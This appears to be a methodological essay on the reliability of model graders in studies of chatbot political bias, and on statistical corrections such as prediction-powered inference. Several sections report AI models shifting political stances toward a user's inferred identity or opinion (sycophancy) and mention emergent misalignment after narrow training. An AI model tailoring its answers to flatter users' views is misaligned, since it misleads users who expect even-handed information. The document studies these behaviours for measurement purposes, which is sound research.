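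Sonnet's reading is closer to Anthropic's definition, which requires similar depth, engagement and evidence on both sides. A model that argues one side's case and gives the other a polite non-answer isn't even-handed by that definition, so Llama 4 probably treats the two sides less evenly than the other models. But the 66% figure reflects both Llama 4's behaviour and a strict reading of the rubric, and a grader that read the rubric as GPT-5 did would probably give a higher figure.

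The 5-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is less secure. With 1,350 pairs per model, its standard error is about 1 point, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But if the graders disagree on 8% of each model's pairs, changing the grader could move each model's score by up to 8 points, and the two scores could move in opposite directions.

Anthropic also correlated the graders' scores for whole models. For even-handedness, the correlation between Sonnet and GPT-5 was 0.86. This is weak evidence that the two graders ranked the top models in the same order, because Llama 4 is so far below the rest. If a second grader also gave Llama 4 66% but reversed the order of the other five, so that GPT-5 got 97% and Gemini 89%, the correlation would still be 0.90.

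The even-handedness score doesn't show which side gets the better answers. A model that favours the left in 17% of pairs and the right in another 17% would score 66%, the same as one that favours the left in 34%. The grader already chooses between the two answers, so Anthropic could publish how often each side gets the better answer without further grading.

In June 2026, Anthropic's public documentation still described version 1 of the test, with Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Using the same version and grader keeps scores for later models comparable with the original scores.

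### Cut-offs and rates

If Sonnet gives many pairs a probability close to the 0.5 cut-off, a grader that gives only slightly lower probabilities can reduce a model's score by several points.

Anthropic's second measure, the share of answers that acknowledge opposing perspectives, gives an idea of how much a cut-off can matter. Sonnet rates each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it hedges, and the answer counts if the combined probability of a 4 or a 5 reaches the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, the published rates were 46% for Opus 4.1, 35% for Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok 4 and 31% for Llama 4. As a grader, GPT-5 gave direct ratings instead, because its token probabilities aren't available. To match these ratings as closely as possible, Anthropic had to lower the cut-off for the Claude graders from 0.5 to 0.1, so an answer could count as acknowledging the other side even if the Claude grader gave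 that a low probability.

GPT-5 must therefore have counted more answers as acknowledging the other side than Sonnet did at the original cut-off, and the published rates would probably be higher with GPT-5 as the grader. The order of the models is also uncertain because the differences between their rates are small. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic corrected Sonnet 4.5's rate from 28% to 35%, which moved it from just behind Grok 4 and Llama 4 to just ahead of them.

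Research on emergent misalignment has the same problem. The term refers to a model that starts behaving badly in general after training on some narrow task. Betley and colleagues (2025) had answers graded from 0 to 100 and turned these scores into a rate of misaligned answers. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment. Two models have average scores of 60 and 50, and each model's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. The rates then depend on the grader's severity as follows:

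| Grader | Model A (average 60) | Model B (average 50) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 10 points too high | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| Unbiased | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2 |
| Scores 10 points too low | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |

All three graders rate model B as worse, with average scores 10 points apart. But the gap in the rate of misaligned answers is more than three times as large with the harshest grader as with the most lenient one. A shift of this size occurred when Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as an essay grader.

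The effect of grader error on a published rate depends as much on the distribution of scores as on the grader's severity. If 90% of a model's answers score around 95 and the other 10% score around 5, the rate of misaligned answers stays at about 10% even if the grader shifts by 10 points in either direction. Misaligned answers that call for violence may well be this distinct, but those that are merely callous or careless may be less so. A histogram of the scores, or the rate at three or four cut-offs, would let readers judge how clearly the scores separate.

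Some persona studies also discard incoherent answers, which adds a second cut-off. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are misaligned. A strict coherence grader might discard 200 answers, including 60 of the misaligned ones, leaving a misalignment rate of 40 in 800, or 5%. A lenient one might discard 50 answers, including 10 misaligned ones, leaving 90 in 950, or 9.5%. The rates differ by a factor of almost two even if both graders label the same answers as misaligned.

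Human checks of trait graders rarely test the cut-off. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, compared only answers far below and far above theirs. For a study that reports rates, answers near the cut-off are the most useful ones for people to score.

### Shifts in stance

A study can measure how far a model's answers move when the user changes, rather than where the model stands. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short news items on 450 policy dilemmas and asked for comments. Each prompt included a description of the user's political group, an opinion the user had written, both, or neither. Three model graders scored each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The shift is an answer's score minus the score for the prompt with neither.

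The three graders agreed closely on the baseline answers, with rank correlations of at least 0.91 for every pair. The correlations were at least 0.62 for the shift caused by a group description alone, and ranged from 0.38 to 0.76 for the shift caused by a description and an opinion together.

Some decline is to be expected, because a shift contains the errors of two scores. Suppose the true positions have a standard deviation of 5 before and after the change, with a correlation of 0.9 between them, and each grader adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5. The variance of the true shifts is then 2 × 25 × (1 − 0.9) = 5, and the variance of the errors doubles from 2.25 to 4.5. The expected correlations between two graders are

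positions: 25 / (25 + 2.25) = 0.92

shifts: 5 / (5 + 4.5) = 0.53

The graders are equally precise in both cases. Averaging over hundreds of dilemmas removes most of this kind of error, so a low correlation for single shifts doesn't invalidate a model's average shift.

If graders score one-sided answers as more extreme than they are, the error would not average out. It would also exaggerate the shift from a balanced answer to a one-sided one. Subtracting the baseline would not remove this error, because that works only if grader bias is about the same in every condition, as Fu and colleagues assume. One of their examples suggests that graders do exaggerate. Llama 3.3 70B was told that the user belonged to a strongly conservative group and opposed new air-quality rules. It called the rules well-intentioned but warned of the burden on small businesses, and suggested a more balanced approach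 and support for the firms affected. The graders gave this answer an average of +8.5, although the rubric reserves scores of +8 and above for answers that explicitly put right-leaning values first. Many readers would probably place it closer to the centre.

Fu and colleagues' main result would probably hold despite such errors. Models that moved most in response to a group description tended to move least in response to an opinion (rank correlation −0.76 across the 13 models). For Kimi K2.5, the average shifts for left-wing and right-wing groups were 15.8 points apart, but its answers moved slightly against the user's stated opinion. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 4.6 points for group descriptions and 10.3 for opinions. A grader that overreacted to a model's style would tend to exaggerate both of that model's gaps, so it couldn't easily produce this negative correlation.

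The result for both signals together is less certain. The combined shift averaged 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the two separate shifts added up to 6.6 to 10.5. Fu and colleagues conclude that a second signal adds little once the first has moved the model. The scale's upper limit could explain part of this pattern. If a description moves an answer from 0 to +7 and an opinion moves it from 0 to +6, the two together can move it only 10 points, not 13, because scores stop at +10. Random error may also contribute. The study averages the size of each shift regardless of direction, so errors raise the average instead of cancelling out, and adding the two separate shifts counts this increase twice.

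Fu and colleagues advise caution about exact sizes and rankings in the combined condition, where the graders agreed least. Three volunteers scored 100 answers from that condition, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.626 with the graders' averages. This is a fair test of a hard case, but it compares positions, and the study's claims are about shifts. The volunteers used a scale from −3 to +3, so their scores can't directly show whether a shift of 7 points should have been 4. Without a figure for how well the volunteers agreed with one another, it is unclear how much of their disagreement with the graders was noise in the human scores.

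Two of the three graders, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B, also graded their own answers. This matters most for individual examples. When a user from a conservative group expressed a left-wing opinion, GPT-OSS-120B's answers moved right by an average of 6.8 points. Fu and colleagues cite this as one of two cases in which a group description outweighed an opinion. Recomputing the average without GPT-OSS-120B's own grades would be an easy check.

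The study's absolute figures need the most caution. The graders also marked whether each answer had faults such as loaded framing. On energy policy, they found loaded framing in 71% to 93% of the baseline answers, depending on the model, even though the users had shared neutral news items and revealed nothing about their politics. Either most models write slanted comments about neutral news, or the graders have a very low threshold for loaded framing.

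### A contrast that changed sign

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six models in 7,500 longer conversations. A scripted user revealed a view on abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism or pineapple on pizza, then asked the model for its position and pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled each answer as taking a position or not, then gave those that did a score from 0 to 10. They agreed on 93.9% of the labels, and their scores correlated at 0.923 across the 16,076 answers they both scored.

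Despite this correlation, one grader scored Grok 4.3's condemnation of Nazism as stronger with a sympathetic user than with a neutral one, while the other scored it as weaker. With both graders' scores combined, condemnation from Grok and Gemma 4 seemed to weaken under repeated pressure for a direct answer. Grok's average fell from 10 in its first answers to 7.3 after the last push, and Gemma's fell from 10 to 5.3.

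The drop occurred because the graders saw the models' answers but not the question. The last prompt asked for a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil, and most models replied with a single "Yes." Without the question, that reply was ambiguous, and in many cases one grader gave it a 5 and the other a 0. Timoneda therefore scored short affirmative answers as 10, their meaning in context, and Grok's and Gemma's averages returned to 10.

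The correlation of 0.923 didn't reveal the problem because it pools topics with very different typical scores. The fix is convincing because anyone can check what "Yes" meant. Showing the graders the question would have prevented the error, but if a grader sees the whole conversation, the user's politics might also affect its scores.

After discussing abortion, the user asked about gun control, to test whether a model applies what it has learned about the user to a new subject. The two graders' scores for these answers had a correlation of only 0.40, and gun control accounted for 507 of the 806 answers on which the graders differed by at least three points. When both graders' scores were combined, Grok's position moved towards the user's side by 0.27 points for each of the four steps between a strongly conservative and a strongly liberal user. With Opus's scores alone, the effect was not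 statistically significant. Timoneda lists this spillover among the study's five main findings, but on this evidence it depends on which grader is used.

The abortion results depend less on the grader. GPT-5.5's answers moved towards the user by 0.79 points per step with both graders, 0.90 when GPT-5.5 graded alone and 0.67 when Opus did. The size of the shift varies by about a third, but either grader would lead to the conclusion that GPT-5.5 gives liberal and conservative users different answers.

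Refusal rates can depend on the grader even on a trivial subject. When a user with no stated preference asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, DeepSeek V4 Flash declined to take a position in 90% of answers according to the combined labels, but in 18% according to GPT-5.5's labels. The graders disagreed about whether a joking non-answer counts as a view. Timoneda draws no conclusion from these rates, but a similar ambiguity could affect studies that measure how often a model avoids politics.

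Timoneda also checked the graders against 700 answers scored by hand. The answers came from a pilot study of an earlier GPT model on abortion, and the graders excluded 555 of them as refusals or because they disagreed about the label. On the remaining 145, the graders' average score correlated at 0.74 with the hand scores and was 0.54 points lower. None of the 700 answers argued for restricting abortion, so this check can't show whether the graders score conservative answers correctly. Claims about Grok depend on those scores being correct, because its few answers on abortion were mostly conservative.

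The hand scores also raise some doubt about which answers refused to take a position. Timoneda had given 208 of the 555 excluded answers a 6 or a 7, slightly in favour of legal abortion, so a reader may notice a lean in an answer that the graders treat as having none.

### Grader error or elicitation

When two studies disagree about a model's politics, the cause may be the prompts rather than the grader. Studies with fixed replies can show the effect of prompts without grader error, because they have no grader. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, six models answered 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. With no information about the user, each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the user claimed in a single sentence to be a conservative Republican, the share fell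 by 28 to 62 points, to between 14% and 43%.

The models' answers shifted much less when the questioner was a progressive Democrat, which raised the share to between 85% and 93%. The study attributes this to models already assuming a left-leaning questioner. When asked who was probably posing the questions, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies, and on the most partisan questions they expected the questioner to want the Democratic answer 75% of the time. Models can be wrong about the reasons for their own answers, and a share that starts at 77% has little room to rise. Still, the default prompt is evidently not a neutral starting point, so a single-prompt test would not measure a model's fixed position even with a better grader.

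A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. Barmettler asked the models to vote on the Swiss referenda in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 98% of the referenda, but Mistral's model on only 50%. Anthropic reports that system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) can also noticeably affect even-handedness. It ran the Claude models, Grok 4 and Llama 4 with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, a difference that changing the grader would not remove.

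A dispute in 2026 involved the prompts, the choice of questions and the rubric. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) tested chatbots for the *Washington Post* with political questions designed by researchers. The results suggest that chatbots have "clear political leanings", according to Schaul, quoted in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok 4.3 gave the most right-leaning answers of any model, but gave left-leaning ones more often. Gemini overwhelmingly presented both sides, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026).

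A critic then repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The Post had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade reading level, which leaves little room for a second side. Some questions also paired a common view with one that few people hold, such as using the US military to conquer territory for its resources. The critic removed these features one at a time and measured how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments:

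| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's results | 80% | 43% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without questions about fringe positions | 16% | 0% |

Grader error explains little of this decline. The critic's model grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with 178 of 180 labels from the Post. When the critic used the original instructions, the results were also close to the Post's. The Post seems to have labelled the answers correctly, but the request that produced them was unusual.

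Dropping the fringe questions is more debatable than dropping the word limit. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This is a reasonable way to select questions the parties dispute, but it changes what the test measures as well as how fair it is. A short word limit does show which argument a model puts first when it can't include both, but it isn't a good guide to the answers most users see.

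The choice of rubric also had a large effect. A label of "both sides" requires only that an answer include arguments from each. When the critic had model graders look for any preference between the sides, they found at least a slight left-leaning preference in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29% of Claude's. The Post's broad conclusion that GPT-5.5 leans left therefore holds, but its figure of 80% for one-sided answers does not apply to ordinary use. Claude was less left-leaning than GPT-5.5 on every version of the test, so that comparison seems fairly reliable.

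More realistic answers were also harder to grade. GPT-5.6 Sol and a second grader, Claude Fable 5, disagreed mostly about the longer answers that the models wrote without the word limit. Fable sometimes accepted an answer as two-sided when it mentioned right-wing ideas but gave them little credence. Graders have less to disagree about in a 30-word answer, so the Post's format made the labels more reliable but the answers less typical. Researchers can measure the effect of the grader by having a second one score the saved answers, and the effect of the prompt format by having the original grader score new answers to a more natural version of the prompts.

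## Correcting model scores with a small set of human scores

Re-scoring saved answers with a second model grader shows how much a result depends on the grader, but not which grader is right. If people also score a random sample of the answers, a researcher can estimate the difference between the model grader's average score and the average people would have given, then subtract it from the model grader's average, as in calibration with anchor answers.

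Suppose a model grader scores 10,000 of a chatbot's answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average score is 62. A researcher then picks 200 answers at random for people to score. On those 200 answers, the model grader's average is 61 and the human average is 54, so the grader scores about 7 points too high. The corrected average for all 10,000 answers is 62 − 7 = 55.

The human average of 54 is also a fair estimate, but it doesn't use the model scores. The grader gave the 200 answers an average of 61 and the full set 62, so the sample probably contains slightly too many low-scoring answers. The corrected figure adds this one-point difference to the human average.

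### Prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians know this calculation as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. For an average, their estimate is

corrected average = (1/N) × Σ f − (1/n) × Σ (f − y)

where f is a model score and y a human score. The first sum covers the N answers with model scores, and the second covers the n answers that both have scored. The standard error is

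√(variance of the differences f − y / n + variance of the model scores / N)

Suppose the standard deviations are 12 for the differences, 20 for the model scores and 22 for the human scores. The standard error of the corrected average is then √(144/200 + 400/10,000), or 0.87. From the human scores alone it would be 22/√200, or 1.56. The 95% interval runs from 53.3 to 56.7 with the model scores and from 51.0 to 57.0 without them. Matching that precision with human scores alone would take about 640 of them. (The formula treats the 200 answers and the 10,000 as separate samples, but an overlap this small makes almost no difference.)

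Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 200 human-scored answers. Having the model grade a million answers would lower the standard error only to 0.85, so money is better spent on more human scores.

Only errors that vary from answer to answer widen the interval, because the subtraction removes the grader's average error, however large it is. In the example, the standard deviations imply a correlation of 0.84 between model and human scores. If the correlation were 0.3, the standard error would rise to 1.77, and the researcher would do better to ignore the model grader. Using the model grader improves precision in this example only if the correlation is above about 0.45.

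A refinement called PPI++ avoids this loss by giving the model scores a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average + λ × (model average on all answers − model average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimate, and λ = 0 gives the human average. The researcher picks the λ that minimizes the standard error. At a correlation of 0.3, the best λ is about 0.32, and the standard error is 1.49, slightly lower than with the human scores alone.

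The same method works for rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formulas for yes-or-no grades and shows that the original estimate is unbiased at any sample size. That estimate can still be imprecise, especially for rare faults. Suppose 10% of answers are sycophantic, and a grader flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It grades 89% of answers correctly but flags 17% as sycophantic. With 200 human labels and 10,000 model labels, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points for the original estimate, 2.1 for the human labels alone and 1.8 for PPI++.

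Tests by other researchers support the method's intervals. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compared it with a correction from 2020 and found that only prediction-powered inference gave intervals with the stated coverage. The 2020 method worked only under very strong assumptions, such as that the prediction model was already correct, in which case uncorrected predictions would also have worked.

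People sometimes score smaller units than the claim is about. In search evaluation, for example, they judge single documents, but the published measure describes the results for a whole query. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the estimator to this case and tests it on a public benchmark and a live product experiment. A chatbot study would face the same problem if people scored single replies but the claim was about whole conversations.

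### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a closely related method for social scientists, who usually want to explain scores rather than just average them. The researcher sets the probability π that people will score each answer, and draws the sample accordingly. A statistical model then learns to predict the human score from the grader's score and other known features, such as length. To prevent overfitting, the prediction for each answer comes from a version fitted to other answers. Each answer then gets a pseudo-score:

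pseudo-score = prediction + (human score − prediction) / π

Answers without a human score keep their predicted score. The researcher can use the pseudo-scores in an ordinary regression, for example with terms for the graded model or the topic.

In the running example, π is 200/10,000, or 0.02. If the prediction is the grader's own score, an answer that the grader scored 61 and a person scored 54 gets a pseudo-score of 61 + (54 − 61)/0.02 = −289. The 7-point difference is multiplied by 50 because the answer represents 50 in the full set. The result makes no sense as a score for one answer, but the average of all 10,000 pseudo-scores is again 55.

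Answers can have different probabilities of being chosen for human scoring, as long as the researcher knows the probabilities and none is zero. If a model grader seems unreliable on long answers, people could score 10% of those and 1% of the short ones. Dividing by π, each answer's probability of being chosen, then keeps the long answers from counting too much.

Egami and colleagues show why high accuracy is no substitute for a correction. In one simulation, the machine labels were 90% accurate, but the regression's 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the method on 18 real datasets. On 17 of these, the task was to estimate how common a category was, with labels from the language model Flan-UL2. The results for three of them, with 100 human labels each, were as follows:

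| Dataset | Accuracy of model labels | Typical error, uncorrected | Typical error, human labels only | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

The errors are in percentage points. Correction removed a large bias in the first two cases, though the model's poor toxicity labels added almost nothing to the human ones. For emotion, the uncorrected estimate was closer to the truth on average, because its bias was small and correcting it added noise. But a researcher can't know that the bias is small without human labels, and the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. Flan-UL2 is very old, so these results are better evidence about the estimators than about current graders.

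### A separate correction for each graded model

To save money, a researcher might pool the human scores for several chatbots and apply one correction to all of them. This fails when the grader treats the chatbots differently. Suppose it scores model A 11 points too high and model B 3 points too high, and the human scores cover both equally:

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model grader's average | 65 | 60 | +5 |
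| After a pooled correction of 7 | 58 | 53 | +5 |
| After separate corrections of 11 and 3 | 54 | 57 | −3 |

Subtracting the same number from both averages can't change the gap between them, however many human scores went into that number.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this failure. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, so the true gap in accuracy was available. Mistral Large graded each answer as correct or incorrect. The shared correction used the Rogan-Gladen formula, which comes from medical testing:

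corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers the grader marks as correct, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers it marks as incorrect. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are correct.

| Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | Biology | Maths |
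|---|---|---|
| True | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Shared correction | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Separate corrections with PPI++ | +14.9 | −0.9 |

When two models share a correction, the formula divides the measured gap by J. If J is between 0 and 1, this enlarges the gap without changing its sign. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing the measured gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33, so the shared correction apparently came from Qwen's answers. The corrected gap's 95% interval, from −49.3 to −19.4, lay entirely on the wrong side of zero.

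Using Gemma 4 31B as a second grader would not have revealed the error, because it also scored Qwen higher, by 11.5 points. Gemma 4 31B is from the same family as one of the graded models.

Separate corrections recovered the right direction in biology, but the estimated lead was about three times the true one. Three of the four PPI++ intervals (two graders, each with two amounts of labelled data) missed the true value. A single unlucky sample may explain all three misses. When J is low, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled answers, so if those happened to favour Gemma, all four estimates would be too high. Fiedler advises reporting J for each graded model and the difference between them, and making a weaker claim when J is low. In maths, however, the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance, and the shared correction still gave a misleading gap. His tests cover only yes-or-no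 grades.

Separate corrections need human scores for every graded model. With the standard deviations from the running example and 10,000 model scores per chatbot, a study would need roughly these numbers to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% level:

| True gap | Human scores per model, with correction | Human scores per model, without model scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 90 | 300 |
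| 3 points | 270 | 840 |
| 2 points | 670 | 1,900 |

These figures treat the two sets of answers as independent. If both chatbots answer the same prompts and people score both chatbots' answers to the same subset of those prompts, a smaller number may be enough. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for planning such studies.

Pooled human scores can still help if they aren't the only correction. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) uses labels from related tasks to learn how model scores relate to human ones, then corrects the remaining error with each task's own labels. If the pooled step reduced the standard deviation of the differences from 12 to 9, each chatbot would need a little over half as many human scores.

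### The regression in *Skewed Score*

Dubois and colleagues estimate the grader's errors and the difference between models in one regression. An answer's position on the hidden scale mentioned in the first section is

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × graded model + β₃(grader, graded model)

"Grader" is +1 for a model grader and −1 for a person, so the difference in severity is 2β₁. "Graded model" is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. The β₃ terms, one for each pairing of grader and graded model, measure whether a grader favours a particular model. Estimated cut-points c then turn positions into scores:

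P(score ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ − c_j))

The regression is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term, with their probabilities. *LLM judges on trial*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, recommends this approach partly because evaluation data are often noisy or limited.

In one case study, a hypothetical researcher has models A and B each answer 50 questions. She and a model grader both score all 100 answers with a ten-point rubric. In the regression, the model grader scores lower than she does and A outperforms B, and the 95% intervals for both differences exclude zero. She can therefore choose A even though the graders differ in severity.

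A difference in grader severity affects some scores more than others because the cut-points are unevenly spaced, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every score would misrepresent it. The cut-points on either side of a 6 are 1.82 apart, at 1.29 and 3.11, while those on either side of a 9 are only 0.62 apart, at 5.60 and 6.22. If a grader is harsher by 1 unit, an answer at 5.9 drops to 4.9 and its median score falls from 9 to 8, but an answer at 2.9 drops to 1.9 and its median score remains 6.

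The regression can also support a claim that two graders are practically equivalent. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a difference as negligible if its whole interval lies between −0.18 and 0.18 on the hidden scale. An interval within that range is stronger evidence of equivalence than a non-significant difference, which may only mean that the sample was small.

That first case study leaves out the β₃ terms, so its estimate of the gap between A and B mixes human and model judgements. If the researcher saw no difference and the model grader strongly preferred A, the estimated gap would be roughly half the size of the grader's preference. With 200 human scores and 10,000 model scores, it would be nearly the full size. A later case study adds a second model grader and the β₃ terms. Its results suggest that each grader favours the model from its own family, but the intervals overlap, and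 Dubois and colleagues say that a firm conclusion would need more data.

For paired comparisons, the analysis includes a term for the difference in length between the two answers, with a separate effect for each grader. In the paper's example, the model grader favours longer answers more than the researcher does.

All the case studies use simulated data, so they show what the regression can detect but not how current graders behave. The regression's estimates can also be wrong if its formula leaves out a kind of grader error, for example if a grader is too harsh only on refusals and the formula has no term for refusals. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require the researcher to know what kinds of error the grader makes, but the regression may be more informative about what causes the errors. A study with human scores for each graded model can use both methods.

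### Limits of the human sample

The corrected average of 55 estimates the average score these raters would have given all 10,000 answers. Suppose the raters were half Democrats, who gave the 200 answers an average of 58, and half Republicans, who gave them 50. The corrected average would be 59 by the Democrats' standard and 51 by the Republicans', and the standard error of 0.87 doesn't reflect this disagreement. As with uncorrected human ratings, it is better to report the groups separately.

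*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human scores are an unreliable gold standard, because people can be swayed by apparent authority and overlook misinformation. Random errors in the human scores only widen the interval, but errors that people share bias the corrected average. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate human labels, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses labels that contain errors.

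A non-random sample can distort the corrected average as much as biased raters can. If the researcher picks clear, easy answers, the grader's average error on them might be 3 points instead of 7. The corrected average would then be 59, and the interval around it would probably be narrower, because graders judge easy answers more consistently. A random sample can have the same problem if raters skip the long or confusing answers. The sample also has to come from the answers under study.

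As in any test of a grader, researchers who revise the rubric to fit the first human-scored sample need a new sample afterwards. Otherwise the correction will be too small.

As with the essay graders, correcting an average does little for single scores. An answer that the grader scored 62 becomes a 55, but if the differences between human and model scores are roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 12, the human score could easily be anywhere from 31 to 79. Counting the adjusted scores below 50 would therefore not give a reliable rate of left-leaning answers. The researcher should instead label each human and model score as below 50 or not, then apply the correction to the labels.
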